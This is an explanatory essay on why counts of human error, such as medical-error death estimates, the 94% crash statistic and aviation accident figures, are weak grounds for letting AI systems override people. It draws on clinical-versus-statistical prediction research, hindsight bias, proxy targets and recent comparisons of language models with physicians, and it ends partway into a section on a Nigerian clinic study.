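# Why track records of human error are weak grounds for AI override

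## What is the argument from human error to AI override?

The argument from human error to AI override is that a computer system should prevail when it and a person disagree, because people get a certain kind of decision wrong at a measurable rate and the system gets it wrong less often. Courts, hospitals, universities and employment offices all face versions of this argument because they make decisions about individuals that rest on predictions, such as whether a defendant will return for trial or whether a student will pass. The argument is much older than modern AI. Psychologists were debating it by the middle of the twentieth century, when the "system" was a formula that a clerk could work out by hand, and much of the best evidence still comes from that debate.

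A *track record* is a statistic that summarises how past decisions turned out, such as an error rate. *AI override* means that an AI system's choice takes effect over that of the person concerned (a patient, an applicant) or the person responsible (a doctor, a judge). In many studies, "override" means the reverse, such as a doctor dismissing a computer's advice, which is more clearly called a *departure*.

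### Advice, warnings, defaults, blocks and replacement

Software can influence a decision to very different degrees. Its weakest role is to advise, giving a score or a recommendation and leaving the decision to a person. Judges in much of the United States receive such advice before they rule on pretrial release. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of the population lives in jurisdictions that have these tools. People can also ignore advice. One large pilot gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers mostly ignored it.

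A warning goes further because it interrupts the person. For example, a nurse who gets an alert that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has to act on it or dismiss it. A default puts the system's choice into effect unless someone changes it. A block stops the person's choice from going through, as when ordering software rejects a prescription. Under full replacement, the system makes the choice without a person.

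An AI overrides a person when it blocks their choice, or when it replaces them fully and chooses differently than they would have. Advice and warnings are not override, since the person's choice still takes effect. Defaults are harder to classify because they vary in how easily the person can notice and change them. A doctor who sees the default and can change it with one click still makes the decision. If changing it requires a form and a senior colleague's signature, the default works much like a block, and it makes sense to count it as one.

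A decision rule can replace human judgment while hardly ever overriding it. The psychologist Robyn Dawes and his colleagues at Oregon used a cut-off on grades and test scores for part of their graduate admissions. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that the cut-off could have removed 55% of the applicants whom the admissions committee had considered and rejected, without removing any it had accepted. Dawes then told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, but included some from below it who had strengths that the scores missed. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of those applicants highly enough to give them a chance. The cut-off therefore saved work by making some of the committee's decisions for it and, on this evidence, never went against a decision the committee would have made. The argument from error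 concerns the harder cases, in which the person would have chosen differently.

### The premises

The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl gave the argument what is probably its plainest statement. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, imagine a dean's committee and an equation that work from the same facts about an applicant to dental school. The equation forecasts success and the committee forecasts failure. It is no use for the school to reply that it values both methods, because it cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Disagreements like this are common, so someone has to ask which method tends to do better. In steps:

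1. People who make decisions of a given kind are wrong at some rate.
2. The system is wrong at a lower rate.
3. When the two disagree, only one choice can take effect.
4. So the system's choice should take effect.

Grove and Meehl argue that group rates can guide decisions about a single patient, against the common objection that such rates describe only groups. In their example, a dictator makes a prisoner play one round of Russian roulette and choose between a revolver with five live rounds and one empty chamber and a revolver with one live round and five empty chambers. No prisoner who wants to live would call the odds irrelevant because there will be only one shot. They grant that the objection points to a real difficulty, since any patient belongs to many groups with different rates, and the probability depends on which group one picks. But a person who knows nothing that sets this case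 apart has no better guide than the rate.

### One thousand cases

Suppose a person and a system each answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. The person gets 100 wrong and the system gets 60 wrong. Both are wrong on 20 of the questions.

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Person wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Because there are only two possible answers, the person and the system disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. That happens in 80 + 40 = 120 cases, and the system is right in 80 of them, or two thirds. If the system always overrode the person, it would correct 80 of the person's errors and introduce 40 new ones, reducing the total from 100 to 60.

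The result does not depend on the choice of 20 for the shared errors. If the person makes *p* errors, the system makes *s*, and they share *b*, then the system is right in *p* − *b* of the disagreements and the person is right in *s* − *b*. Because *b* is subtracted from both, whichever party makes fewer errors overall is right in more than half of the disagreements. The overlap affects only the size of that majority. With no shared errors, the system would be right in 100 of 160 disagreements. If the person had also made all 60 of the system's errors, there would be 40 disagreements and the system would be right in every one. The argument is therefore valid for cases like these, and anyone who accepts the two rates and has nothing else to go on should favor the system's answer.

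The person's 100 errors don't show who should prevail unless we also know about the system's 60. A worse system might be wrong in 150 of the same cases, again sharing 20 errors with the person. The two would then disagree in 210 cases, and the person would be right in 130 of them, even though the person's error rate is still one in ten. A figure for how often doctors misdiagnose or judges misjudge therefore has no bearing on who should prevail until someone supplies the system's errors in the same cases.

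### The evidence that formulas do better

Psychologists have compared experts' predictions with those of fixed rules. Meehl brought the early comparisons together in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" means that an expert weighs the facts in the head, and "statistical" or "actuarial" means that a fixed rule combines them. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, reproduces the book's conclusion that in all but one of 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict one is, the statistical predictions were about as good as the expert's or better. Meehl was more careful than some later users of the book. He complained that he could learn too little from the studies about how skilled the clinicians were, and noted that nearly all the studies forecast success in training, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis.

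Some of the gaps were large. In 1941 the psychologist Wittman compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Grove and Meehl reprint figures showing that the scale was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission and the psychiatrists for 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Many of the items were clinical impressions of the kind the psychiatrists formed in their daily work, so the psychiatrists seem to have noticed the relevant information but combined it badly.

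Dawes, Faust and Meehl made the case to a wider scientific readership in *Science* in 1989. Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies, containing 617 separate comparisons, of outcomes ranging from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. They took the median difference within each study and counted it for one side only if it was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the gap between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were about even in 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, presented the full analysis in 2000. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinical prediction was substantially better in 6% to 16%.

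These results are hard to attribute to an unfair comparison, because in most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more than the experts. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because formulas are usually cheaper. That is sensible for a clinic deciding which method to pay for, but it is a much weaker reason to overrule a person. When a person and a formula make the same number of errors on the same yes/no cases, the person is right in half of their disagreements, and nearly half of the 136 studies were roughly ties of this kind.

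A formula can also predict better than people and still predict poorly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in which the interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to what parolees did in the following year (the highest correlation was .06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A formula based on the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of .22, which still leaves about 95% of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

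The evidence so far does not favour override over advice, since people could be shown the formula's answer and left to improve on it. In the few studies that tried this, however, they made it worse. Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis on a personality test, and their judgments were less valid than the rule alone. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen repeated the design with baseball. They told people that, between two candidates for a most-valuable-player award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less, and both groups did worse than the rule. Dawes and colleagues regret that so few settings had been studied. The philosophers Bishop and Trout (2002) nonetheless draw a strong conclusion in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling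 Should Be Enough*, that experts should depart from a statistical rule "only in very unusual circumstances". This comes close to recommending AI override, and it is about the best-supported form of the argument.

### What the example takes for granted

The 1,000 cases were easy to reason about because the example settles in advance several things that real comparisons have to establish.

Human and machine error rates are comparable only if both parties answered the same questions. Grove and Meehl excluded studies that failed this condition, including some that let clinicians reserve judgment on difficult cases while the formula had to predict for everyone. The condition can also fail when a system is used in a new place. A vendor's error rate from one set of hospitals does not establish the rate in another. Liu and colleagues cite outside tests in which a widely used sepsis model missed 67%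 of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. Grove and Meehl expected most formulas to keep outperforming local experts in new settings. For doubters, they suggest an easy check, which is to have someone tally the formula's hits and misses on a few hundred local cases. They demand the same check of any clinician who claims to be better than the formula.

Everyone also accepted the same definition of "wrong." In the Pennsylvania study, a parolee "failed" by committing a crime, absconding, or breaking a technical condition of release, but someone who cares only about crime would count only the first. The recorded outcome is often a *proxy*, a quantity used in place of the one that matters, as medical cost might be used in place of medical need.

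A correct prediction also does not guarantee a good decision. Nearly all the evidence above is about the accuracy of predictions, whereas override concerns decisions. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who picks a treatment is relying on a prediction. That is true, but the person choosing needs to predict how the patient would fare both with and without the treatment. A formula can be excellent at identifying who will do badly and still be useless for identifying who can be helped. Liu and colleagues point to early-warning systems in education. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on such data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for flagging likely dropouts suggested little or no effect.

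The tally of 100 against 60 also gives every error equal weight. A *false positive* is acting when no action was needed, such as jailing a defendant who would have returned for trial. A *false negative* is failing to act when action was needed, such as sending home a patient with sepsis. If one kind is much worse, the party with fewer errors may do more harm.

The example supplies the correct answers for all 1,000 cases, but in practice the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, accept the finding of Meehl, Dawes and Grove that models predict better than people, but raise this problem. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. Court files don't contain this *counterfactual outcome*, meaning what would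 have happened under a different choice. A model trained on the files of released defendants estimates the risk among people whom judges chose to release, which may differ from the risk among everyone who comes before them. The parole study has the same problem. The board made 743 final decisions and granted parole in 84.7% of them. The other prisoners, about 114, had no year on parole to follow up, so neither the interviewer's predictions nor the formula's could be scored for them.

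Finally, the example assumes that the person has no *private information*, meaning relevant knowledge that is missing from the system's data. Such information could identify some of the 40 disagreements in which the person is right.

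## How are human errors counted?

In the example of the 1,000 questions, someone had already marked every answer right or wrong. Published figures for human error rarely have such a firm basis. Instead, someone reviews a death or a crash and judges whether a person made a mistake and whether the mistake mattered. Two famous American figures, one for deaths from medical error and one for car crashes, depend heavily on how people made these judgments.

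### Deaths from medical error

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The two figures are scaled up from separate studies and are not a margin of error. In both studies, researchers searched hospital charts for *adverse events*, meaning injuries caused by medical care rather than by the illness. The higher figure is based on a New York study, in which 13.6% of adverse events led to death, and the lower on a study in Utah and Colorado, in which 6.6% did.

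A review from 2000, *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, compared the Institute's claims with the studies behind them. The studies supported the claim that adverse events occur in 2.9% to 3.7% of admissions. They gave weaker support to the claim that about half of these events were preventable, because the original researchers had not defined "preventable" or formally tested how reliable such judgments were. The Institute's estimate of preventable deaths had the least support.

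Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, later gave a much larger figure of 251,454 deaths a year, which would make error the third leading cause of death in the United States. They took four earlier estimates of how often hospital patients die from preventable harm and applied each to the 35.4 million admissions of 2013. The results ranged from 134,581 to 400,201 deaths, and 251,454 is their unweighted average.

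Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016) point out in *Estimating deaths due to medical error* that three of the four estimates came from chart reviews that had found 12, 9 and 14 deaths. The highest national figure, 400,201, was extrapolated from the review that found nine deaths among 795 admissions. Each of those nine deaths therefore represents about 44,000 deaths nationwide, as many as the Institute's lower estimate.

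The chart reviewers also set out to measure harm, and had no stated method for deciding whether the harm caused the death. Shojania and Dixon-Woods imagine an intensive care patient whose organs are failing from sepsis. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic to which the patient has a known allergy, and a rash appears. The doctor changes the drug, and a week later the patient dies of organ failure. The patient suffered a preventable adverse event and then died, but the error probably didn't cause the death. Scaling the results up to the whole country added another problem, because the samples didn't all resemble the national mix of patients. One contained only patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, whereas the most common reason for a hospital stay nationally is being born.

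Researchers who examine deaths directly and ask whether better care would have prevented them usually get much lower numbers. In the largest such study that Shojania and Dixon-Woods cite, trained reviewers thought 3.6% of hospital deaths had at least an even chance of being avoidable. About 700,000 people die in American hospitals each year, so that rate would mean roughly 25,000 avoidable deaths, a tenth of Makary and Daniel's figure.

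### How far reviewers agree

Even the lower number depends on doctors' opinions about what would have happened under different care. Hayward and Hofer tested those opinions in 2001 by having several doctors judge the same deaths. Thirteen physicians wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at veterans' hospitals. They judged that about 6% of the patients would have survived with optimal care, but only 0.5% would have left hospital and lived another three months in reasonable health. Excluding patients who were close to death anyway therefore cuts the count by a factor of twelve.

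Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, thought it indefensible to leave those patients out. Leape had helped lead the New York study and served on the Institute of Medicine's committee, and so was not neutral, but several of Leape's objections are strong. Six per cent of 111 is only seven patients, and elderly veterans are a poor sample of the country. Leape also noted that 6% is close to the 8% the New York researchers had found, so by that measure the new study confirmed the old one.

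*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) later analysed the same reviews and found very little agreement about individual cases. A single review had a reliability of 0.23 for the American deaths and 0.27 for a British set of 191. Reliability here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. The rest comes from differences between reviewers and from inconsistency. With a reliability of about 0.25, a hospital would need to average 12 independent reviews to reach 0.8, the level the researchers wanted for a decision about any one death.

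Disagreement of this kind also inflates the count. Suppose most deaths in a sample had about a 10% chance of being preventable. Individual reviewers' estimates will scatter around that value, and because they can't go below zero, nearly all large errors will be overestimates. Some estimates will exceed 50%, and those deaths will be counted as preventable. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues removed the scatter statistically, they found that a typical reviewer would call fewer than 1% of deaths probably or definitely preventable. They recommend asking reviewers how good the care was instead of counting preventable deaths.

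In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, committee members who reviewed the same hospital deaths twice agreed well on whether an injury had occurred, but only fairly on whether anyone could have prevented it. An "error rate" based on judgments of preventability is therefore much less reliable than one based on whether an injury occurred.

### The 94% figure for car crashes

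The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes goes back to the *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Between 2005 and 2007, its researchers went to crash scenes, interviewed drivers and witnesses, and reconstructed what had happened. For each crash, they identified the event that made it imminent and then a "critical reason" for that event, often the last failure in the causal chain. They normally chose one reason and assigned it to a driver, a vehicle or the surroundings. The agency acknowledged that this choice could be subjective.

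One of the agency's examples shows why. A woman in a pickup truck tried to pass a minivan in heavy rain, on a curve where the road narrowed from four lanes to three. She felt the back of the truck slip, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers listed the tyres and the wet road as associated factors, but gave the critical reason as a driver's decision error, driving too fast for the conditions. Someone else could reasonably have chosen the tyres. In another crash, a driver went through a stop sign completely covered by leaves and branches, and the researchers assigned the critical reason to the road.

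NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) reports that researchers assigned the critical reason to drivers in 94% of crashes, to vehicles in 2% and to the surroundings in 2%, with the rest unknown. It warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". It also explains that researchers inspected vehicles mainly by looking at the outside, so they may have missed internal faults.

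According to a January 2022 Associated Press story in TTNews, *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, the federal transportation department and state agencies dropped the warning and turned the finding into a claim that 94% of *serious* crashes happened "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. Calling the crashes serious was also wrong, because nearly half of the drivers in the survey had no injury and fewer than 1% died. The survey covered crashes in which emergency medical services attended and a vehicle needed towing.

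Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, criticized the claim that driver error causes 94% of crashes. She called it dangerous because it relieves everyone except the driver of responsibility. NHTSA removed the claim from its materials within days, Streetsblog reported in *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022). *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still repeats that the agency attributes 94% of crashes to driver error, although it also warns that the label "human error" tends to hide the underlying causes.

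In 2026, Homendy presented the findings on a midair collision that had killed 67 people near Washington. She argued in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the Midair Collision* that human error in complex systems is a consequence of deeper failures. One of her examples was a train that derailed in Missouri in 2022 after hitting a dump truck at a crossing. The Board found that the crossing's design made approaching trains hard to see, when it could have blamed the truck driver. The state then dealt with 49 other crossings as well.

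A simpler objection is that the 94% is a share of crashes, not of trips or miles, so it would not be an error rate even if the coding had been perfect. People were driving nearly all of the cars in the survey, so a driver was nearly always there to make the last mistake. The share could be 94% whether drivers crashed every thousand miles or every million. Deciding whether a machine should drive requires crashes per mile for people and for the machine on similar roads. That comparison might well favour the machine, and it would be far better evidence than the 94%.

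### Judging a decision after seeing how it ended

Anyone reviewing a death or a crash already knows the ending. One way this affects their judgment is through *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, once one knows that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asking how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who had not been told the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. He told other groups that the war had ended in one of the other three ways, and they too rated the ending they were given as more likely than people who had not been told the result did. The effect persisted in a further experiment, in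 which he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending.

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. People can do this even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments on it in 1988. In one case, a physician decides to perform a heart operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his chest pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Baron and Hershey varied whether the man survived. Students rated the thinking behind the decision as better when he did, even though the physician had the same information either way. When asked whether outcomes should count in such ratings, the students mostly said no.

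Doctors also judge other doctors' care partly by how badly the patient was hurt. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which a patient had suffered harm under anaesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case with identical care, but made a temporary injury permanent or a permanent one temporary. Each of 112 anaesthesiologists read one version of each case. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. Changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

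These are large effects for a change that had nothing to do with the quality of care. A review of hospital deaths looks only at cases with the worst outcome, so the reviewers probably find more poor care than they would in the same charts with the outcome removed. The bias also skews a comparison if it affects only one side. Suppose a hospital asks a panel to explain each case in which a doctor rejected a system's advice and the patient died, but not the deaths in cases where the doctor followed the advice. The panel will often find that rejecting the advice was a mistake, partly because of hindsight.

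### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The operation in Baron and Hershey's case also shows why a bad outcome is weak evidence of a bad decision. If 100 patients have such an operation, and it is the best option for each of them, about eight will still die. A hospital that counted each death as an error would record about eight errors where there were none. Counting bad outcomes also misses bad decisions that turn out well, such as driving home drunk without having an accident.

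Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that outcomes are a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions. One is that the person has the right incentives. A surgeon whose hospital penalises every death has a reason to turn away high-risk patients who would benefit from surgery, and doing so improves the surgeon's record. Another is that the person has had enough information to learn the true probabilities. A doctor seeing a rare disease for the first time lacks that information, and may make the best choice open to them but still do worse than someone with records of thousands of cases.

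An alternative is to score each decision against what experts would have chosen, but Helzner points out that experts disagree, so the score depends on the choice of experts. The hospital reviewers had the same problem. Helzner instead proposes measuring how consistent a person's choices are with one another, given some beliefs about the odds and some view of what is at stake. This measure doesn't depend on luck, but it can't settle a dispute between a person and a machine, because someone can be perfectly consistent and have badly mistaken beliefs.

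Outcomes are still useful evidence over many decisions, because luck tends to even out. If one surgeon loses 16 patients in 100 and colleagues with similar patients lose 8, the hospital has good reason to investigate. The comparison works because the patients are similar. The studies comparing experts with formulas are much stronger evidence than a count of deaths or crashes for a similar reason. Both sides predicted the same recorded outcomes, so an unlucky case counted against both, and no reviewer had to decide afterwards whether anyone had been careless.

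### Saves that nobody records

Accident records also usually contain no cases like the 40 in which the person was right and the system was wrong. When a person notices a problem and fixes it, there is no accident and nobody opens a file, so better reviewing cannot fill this gap.

Aviation gives some idea of how many such cases there may be. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA note that analysts implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that people have used this figure to argue for a much smaller role for pilots. They contrast it with an earlier government and industry study, which found that crews manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. That makes about 200,000 malfunctions per million flights, compared with roughly one or two accidents.

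Most of the 200,000 malfunctions are minor, and aircraft have backup systems, so they should not all be counted as saves. Nobody knows how many would have ended in an accident if the crew had done nothing. But if just one in 10,000 would have, crews would be preventing 20 accidents per million flights, at least ten times as many as occur. Under that assumption, removing the pilots without replacing what they do would make flying far more dangerous, even though human error was a factor in most of the accidents on record.

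When people prevent a disaster, the event sometimes enters the record because it was spectacular, but even then it can appear among the failures. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an airliner over New York, and the crew landed it on the Hudson River without losing a passenger. The event counts as an accident because the aircraft was wrecked.

Machines also have unrecorded saves. An automatic brake that stops a car before a collision leaves as little trace as an alert driver, and automation may be able to handle many of the malfunctions crews handle now. A fair test would therefore cover ordinary operation as well as accidents, count the problems that came up, and compare how often people and the system dealt with them.

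### When a flawed count is still useful

Campaigners for patient safety reasonably reply that the problem is serious on any of the estimates. Medical Xpress (2017) describes a paper by Kevin Kavanagh and coauthors, who put preventable hospital deaths at around 200,000 a year. They add that even 25,000 would mean about five deaths a year in every American hospital, and ask whether anyone would accept such a record from an airline. They also think the healthcare industry, not patients, should have to produce better data.

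The critics accept much of this. Shojania and Dixon-Woods stress that most medical errors do not kill but still cause a great deal of suffering, which a count of deaths leaves out. Chart reviewers can also miss fatal errors. Shojania earlier estimated that about 5% of deaths in American hospitals involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome, and such mistakes are seldom found without an autopsy. Makary and Daniel's figure covers only hospital inpatients, so it leaves out deaths from errors in nursing homes and outpatient surgery. The true number could therefore be higher than the direct reviews suggest, though there is little reason to think it is ten times higher.

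The crash survey is also useful for showing where a safety device might help, which is what Congress wanted it for. Among the crashes that researchers assigned to drivers, about 41% involved a failure to notice something, through inattention, distraction or not looking properly. A device that warns the driver or brakes in time can prevent many of those crashes, whether the driver was distracted through carelessness or by a badly designed dashboard.

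A rough count of errors can be enough to show that a problem deserves money and attention, and a breakdown by type can suggest what to try. Leape says the main message of the Institute of Medicine's report was that injuries come from faulty systems, not faulty doctors and nurses. Anaesthetists had taken that approach for 20 years and had made their specialty much safer by redesigning how they worked, while still making the decisions themselves. Anyone who wants to use the same counts to justify AI override would also need to show that the system would have avoided the errors and still prevented the harm that people prevented.

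## Who chooses the measure of success?

Even a careful count of errors depends on how success is measured. A hospital could score its doctors and a computer system on whether they name the right disease, whether patients recover, what the treatment costs, or how good the notes look to a reviewer. A doctor can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Whoever builds, buys or studies the system usually chooses the measure, and they often pick a quantity already in the records because it is easy to collect. If the people being compared were aiming at something else, some of their good decisions will be counted as mistakes.

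### When cost stands in for need

Many American health systems give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. They find those patients with commercial software that gives each person a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The software automatically identified patients for extra help if their scores were in the top 3%. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year, as a proxy for their need for care.

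The software predicted cost well for both groups. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Someone who can't get time off work to see a doctor may be very ill but cost the system very little. The researchers calculated that removing the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score would raise the proportion of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

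Suppose a doctor at such a hospital has one place left in the programme and two candidates. The first has five chronic illnesses and will cost $5,000 next year because she rarely manages to get to appointments. The second has three and will cost $9,000. The doctor is looking for the sicker patient and chooses the first, while the software chooses the second. If the hospital later checks both choices against its bills, it will record the doctor's choice as an error.

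This doesn't mean the hospital should have left the matter to doctors. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict chronic illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. Doctors had some discretion over who joined the programme, but they corrected only a small part of the software's bias, much less than a model with a better target would have. The manufacturer worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

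### A few wrong marks can reverse the result

A proxy can be accurate in nearly every case and still rank the wrong decision-maker higher. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the person made 100 errors and the system 60, and the system was right in 80 of their 120 disagreements. Suppose the answer key is a proxy that is wrong in 21 of those 80 cases and nowhere else, so it is correct 97.9% of the time. Measured against the real goal, the person was then right in 61 of the disagreements and the system in 59, and the person made 79 errors in all while the system made 81.

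Random mistakes in the key would not normally do this. If they fell evenly across the 120 disagreements, they would hurt both sides, and the system would stay ahead unless the key was wrong more than half the time. But a system trained on a proxy follows the proxy wherever it departs from the real goal, and a person who is pursuing the goal goes the other way. The key's mistakes therefore collect in the very disagreements that are supposed to show who is better. (A system that developers trained on something else can still benefit if it happens to do what the proxy rewards.)

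Someone can check for this problem by judging the disagreements, or a sample of them, against the real goal, without a perfect answer key for all 1,000 cases. With software like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, that would mean looking up how ill the patients were in cases where the doctor's judgment differed from the software's score.

### Doctors against language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do very well in tests of medical reasoning. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons between AI and physicians, all published since 2024. The AI working alone scored higher than physicians without AI in all eight. Most used written cases or actors playing patients.

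In one test in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Each had to list up to five possible diagnoses at three points. The first was triage, when the record held little more than a nurse's note, the main complaint and vital signs such as blood pressure. The second came after an emergency doctor had assessed the patient, and the third on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians, who did not know which lists came from the model, judged whether each list contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

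| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After emergency assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 got 51 patients right, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission it got 62 right, compared with 60 and 53, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. The comparison was fair in that both sides read the same text and the blinding worked. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one grader answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. This is good evidence that o1 was better than these two physicians at this task in the early stages.

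The task was to name the disease that would eventually appear in the patient's record. Kristen Panthagani, who is completing her training in emergency medicine, argues in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, on the newsletter You Can Know Things, that emergency doctors at triage are instead trying to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them. A doctor limited to five possible causes of chest pain will favour dangerous ones such as a heart attack, even if heartburn is more likely. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list may count as a miss, although the doctor did the job properly. The score in this test also left out a separate choice about how much worse it is to miss a heart attack than to raise a false alarm.

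Panthagani would rather know how often each side misses a deadly condition. In another experiment, Brodeur and colleagues measured something close to this with 18 teaching cases involving diagnoses doctors must not miss. From the triage information, an early version of o1 named a median of 92% of these diagnoses, not significantly more than physicians did. With so few cases, that result can't rule out a real difference in either direction.

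Panthagani also points out that both physicians in the emergency test were internal medicine specialists, who do not usually work in triage. They came closest to o1 at admission, the stage they know best. But the longer record at that stage might explain this just as well, because it gave everyone more information.

An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that all the patients had been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The test therefore does not measure how often either side would have raised the alarm over someone who could safely go home. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that nobody analysed where o1 failed, such as whether its errors were concentrated among elderly patients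 or those who did not speak English.

The researchers are open about most of these limits. They call the emergency test a proof of concept and note that emergency department decisions are often about where a patient should go and what to do immediately, not about diagnostic accuracy. Arjun Manrai, a senior author, said in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, that nobody involved in the study thinks its findings support replacing doctors.

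Marking schemes can also favour a particular style of answer. Elsewhere in the same paper, the early version of o1 scored a median of 89% on five patient management cases, while physicians using their normal resources had scored 34% in a previous study. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by the Substack writer allenlimd, examined how the graders awarded points. One question, on unexplained weight loss, offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests. An abdominal scan earned one point, as did asking whether the patient had enough to eat. A long list scores well under these rules, even if ordering everything on it would put the patient through needless procedures. In another experiment, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient with Crohn's disease, and the graders rated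 the plan as helpful.

List length probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between 89% and 34%. The older GPT-4 can also write long lists, but it scored only 42% on the same cases. The objection is even weaker for the emergency test, where nobody could list more than five diagnoses.

The conditions of a test matter too. Microsoft reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) that its system solved 85.5% of a set of very difficult published cases and physicians solved 20%, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet search.

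OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and the much stronger models of late 2026 would very likely do better on the same 76 patients. But a higher score would still only measure how well they list diagnoses, and a hospital deciding whether a model should overrule its emergency doctors needs to know what happens to patients when it does. Scores on different measures don't always rise together. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* cites an evaluation of 31 language models in which their recommendations carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The models' safety correlated only moderately with their performance on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge.

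### Reviewers of notes and doctors who met the patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of the same care at two private clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma and often stand in for doctors in understaffed public clinics, saw each patient and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and drugs. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker could then revise it. This gave the researchers two plans for each patient, one from before the advice and one from after.

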